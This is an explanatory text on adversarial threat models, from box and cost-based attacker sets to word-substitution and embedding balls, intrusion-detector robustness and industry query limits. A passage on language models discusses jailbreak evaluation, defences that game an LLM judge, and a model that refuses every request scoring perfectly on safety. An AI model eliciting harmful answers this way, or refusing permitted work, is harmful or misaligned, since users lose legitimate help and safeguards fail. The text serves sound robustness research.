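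Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with four points. A decision boundary trained against an L_∞ attacker is robust at three of them. If the real attacker can move points further to the right than the L_∞ model assumes, the same boundary is robust at only two. A boundary trained on boxes that match the real attacker's moves is robust at all four.

They applied the method to spam links on Twitter and trained 19 models with different limits. The cheapest successful attack on the best model cost 10.6 times as much as on an ordinary model. That factor depends on the costs they assigned to the features, because their formula for the attacker's cost was built around the same expert ratings. Wider limits generally lowered accuracy and caused more false alarms, but didn't always make the model harder to fool.

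A box is convenient for verification because each feature has its own limit, as under L_∞. But separate limits let the attacker use the full allowance on every feature at once. A box also ignores relations between features, so one around the network record could contain a record whose smallest packet is larger than its mean packet size.

Neither boxes nor rules take into account what the attacker stands to gain. A forged payslip that costs €500 is a bad investment for someone who hopes to make €300 from a small loan, but a good one for someone who hopes to make €20,000. Letting the budget depend on the prize gives

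A(x) = {z ∈ X : cost(x, z) ≤ gain(x)}.

The spammer modelled by Dalvi and colleagues followed this rule with the same reward for every email. If rewards varied with loan size, a lender would need strong protection on large loans but could accept weaker protection on small ones, which a single budget for all applications doesn't allow. However, the lender must estimate both the gain and the cost, and an error in either makes the set wrong.

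### An intrusion detector with 42 adjustable features

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) combines an L_∞ ball with several of these constraints. Its detectors classify network connections as normal or malicious from 82 features. The attacker can change 42 of them, mostly the number, size and timing of the packets it sends. The other 40 stay fixed, including the server's replies and the TCP flags, which are control signals in the packets.

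After each attack step, a program rounds the whole-number features, brings every value back within the range seen in training, and reorders sizes so that minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum. The features are on a logarithmic scale, where a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical value and a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker multiply it by about five.

The table shows the share of malicious connections that each detector caught when it raised false alarms on about 1% of normal traffic. The middle columns give the lowest share caught under any of the attacks. For the last column, Zaro retrained the detectors without one kind of malicious traffic, such as password guessing, and tested them on that kind. Zaro did this for six kinds and averaged the results.

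| Detector | No attack | Budget up to 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Kind of traffic not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

Zaro concludes that robustness to small changes in known attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector will catch new ones. A new kind of attack isn't a manipulation of an old one, so it can lie far outside every ball around the known examples.

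On a sample of connections, an exact solver proved that at a budget of 0.2 the random forest still detects at least 99.8% of them and XGBoost nearly all, so the high figures for the tree ensembles aren't due to weak attack programs. But these proofs apply only to an attacker who can't change the other 40 features. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on those features, but has not checked.

Some of the 42 features are totals that depend on the server's replies as well as the attacker's packets. A stricter rule would let the attacker change only features of its own packets. As Zaro points out, this restriction could only raise the detection rates under attack and widen the gap to the last column.

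A looser rule could narrow the gap, but the study did not test one. A skilled attacker can change some of the 40 fixed features, for example by writing network software that sets the TCP flags in the packets it sends, or by requesting a larger file to get a larger reply. If the trees depend on such features, their detection rates could fall substantially. XGBoost's rate would have to fall from 99.7% to below 40.2% to reverse the conclusion, while the random forest's would only have to fall below 76.2%.

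The conclusion also depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.5, the convolutional network detects fewer altered attacks (18.7%) than attacks of an unseen kind (25.8%). Zaro excludes this budget from the comparison as unrealistically large. That is reasonable for many features, but an attacker can easily multiply a duration by five by pausing, unless the attack depends on speed.

Even with the corrections, most of the altered connections were impossible. Zaro checked eight identities, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration, and found that on average 74% to 93% of altered connections violated at least one. Repeating most of the attacks with all eight enforced made little difference to detection. At budgets up to 0.2, it rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the transformer. A constraint alone cannot help the attacker,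 so the transformer's fall must come either from chance in the search or from recalculated values that lie outside the original ball. Even a record that satisfies all eight identities may match no real sequence of packets.

### Replacing words

Text has no natural measure of what counts as a small change. If a classifier takes word counts as input, replacing *good* with *great* in a film review changes two counts by 1 each, and so does replacing *good* with *awful*. The two changes are the same size under every L_p distance, but only the change to *awful* reverses the review's opinion.

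A word-substitution set avoids this problem by listing acceptable replacements. Each word w has a list S(w) that includes w itself, and the attacker can choose from the list at every position:

A(w_1 … w_n) = S(w_1) × … × S(w_n).

If an attacker can change only *film* to *movie* or *picture* and *good* to *great* or *fine* in "the film was good", A(x) has 3 × 3 = 9 members. For a longer review in which 50 words have five options each, A(x) has about 10^35 members.

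The set has the same structure as a box, because the choice at one position doesn't restrict the choice at another. If the classifier adds up a weight for each word, a tester can find the worst manipulation by picking the worst option at every position, as for an L_∞ attacker. Limiting the attacker to k replaced words adds an L_0 budget, and the attacker then makes the k most damaging replacements. This method doesn't work for a neural network that processes the words together, so a tester has to search or calculate bounds.

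What a robustness result means depends on the lists. *Picture* can replace *film* in a review but not in "a film of oil", so a list that ignores context includes wrong replacements. Several replacements that each preserve a sentence's meaning can also change it when combined. The set leaves out every attack that adds, deletes or reorders words, as well as misspellings a reader would hardly notice.

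Real attacks on text use misspellings. Pierazzi and colleagues describe one, published by Li and colleagues in 2019, that either alters characters within a word or swaps the word for one with a similar meaning. Li and colleagues kept the number of edits small and asked people whether the results were plausible. Their attack did not explicitly account for preprocessing, such as spelling correction.

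### Balls around word vectors

A neural network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings. Embeddings, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so a developer can use the gradient to search for the worst perturbation in an L_2 ball around each embedding and train the network against it, much as for images.

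Suppose that each word's embedding has two numbers, and that *good* is at (1.0, 0.2), *great* at (1.3, 0.4) and *bad* at (0.9, −0.1). *Great* is 0.36 from *good* and *bad* is 0.32 from it, so any ball around *good* that contains *great* also contains *bad*. Real embeddings can have this problem, because *good* and *bad* appear in many of the same sentences. A ball of radius 0.2 contains no word except *good*, so a network that is robust on it resists only changes to the embedding that nobody can make by typing a different word.

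The meaning of a radius also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a developer doubles every embedding and halves the weights that the next layer applies to them, the network gives the same answers, but a ball of radius 0.2 is now half as wide relative to the distances between words. Comparing two networks at the same radius makes sense only if their embeddings have the same scale.

Some defences train language models while perturbing the values computed by layers deeper inside the network. The balls that Laidlaw and colleagues used for images also measured distance inside a network, but they contained only real images, whereas there may be no text that produces these perturbed values. The training may still make a model harder to attack with real text, but only tests with real text can show that.

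Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, count this kind of training among several current language-model defences whose security nobody can analyse formally. They add that some of these defences were less robust than their original tests indicated.

### When any input is allowed

For language models, the question is often whether the model can be made to give a harmful answer at all. The attacker has no original text to stay close to. According to Rando and colleagues, researchers therefore almost always allow any input, which means that

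A(x) = X for every x.

Every test instance now has the same set, so averaging over instances adds no information. Either some input in the set produces a harmful answer or none does. Robust accuracy is therefore the same for a model that rarely fails as for one that often does, as it is with Gilmer and colleagues' attackers who don't start from a given input.

With L_p balls, a tester can compare two defences at a budget of 8/255, or plot robust accuracy at every budget. If the input has no limit, there is no budget to vary, so testers report how often particular attacks succeed. That rate depends on the attacks and the effort put into them. Rando and colleagues report that people still find more damaging inputs for language models than automated programs do, whereas programs do better than people for images. A defence may therefore score well because its testers were less inventive.

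Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is also harder for text, because someone has to judge whether the text is harmful, while an image classifier's answer is right or wrong. Researchers often leave this judgement to another language model, which makes mistakes and may be open to attack. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score by blocking what the judge would mark as harmful. Testers must also measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score. Tests are hard to repeat because many companies change their models without announcing it.

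Rando and colleagues mention the opposing view that this problem may be simpler than the one for images, since the model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour rather than give the correct answer everywhere. Others argue that a realistic problem is worth studying even if it is hard to measure. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real weakness is useful without a precise definition of harm, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower, exactly defined problems. They cite L_p perturbations as an example of how such a problem can help, though they note that even this one remains largely unsolved after a decade.

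### What real attackers can see and afford

A(x) doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how many queries an outsider could send to their system. They compared the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box evasion attacks need.

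| Queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Systems tend to allow either very few queries or any number, while most of the attacks need an amount in between. All 11 attacks would still work on the systems with no limit. Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed more than 100,000 test emails, so could succeed on few of the systems with a limit. The successful email belongs to A(x) in every case.

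Only 4.1% of respondents said that outsiders could both obtain the model and send it inputs, as a white-box attack requires. A black-box attacker only needs to send inputs, which 34.6% said outsiders could do. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through social media and personal contacts, and the questions concerned outsiders, not employees. An attacker may also train a substitute model and need few queries or none. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of how exposed these systems are, but it doesn't measure how many attackers would succeed.

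Grosse and colleagues also cite earlier findings that attacks in practice don't need to be as complex as academic ones. An attacker who can get past a filter with a crude trick has no reason to compute gradients. Raff, Benaroch and Farris write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar case in 2023 for judging attacks by their cost.

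Raff and colleagues ask when a company should pay for a robust model at all. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy a, that a share s of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack on it succeeds. Suppose also that the robust model is less accurate by r but is equally accurate with and without an attack. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

r < a · s.

With a = 95% and s = 1%, the robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, before counting the cost of training it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't currently need robust models and can often reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

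The answer changes if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The same calculation then allows the robust model to be up to 48 points less accurate. But this relies on a very optimistic assumption about the model's accuracy under attack, since the defended networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are on average far less accurate under attack than on unaltered images.
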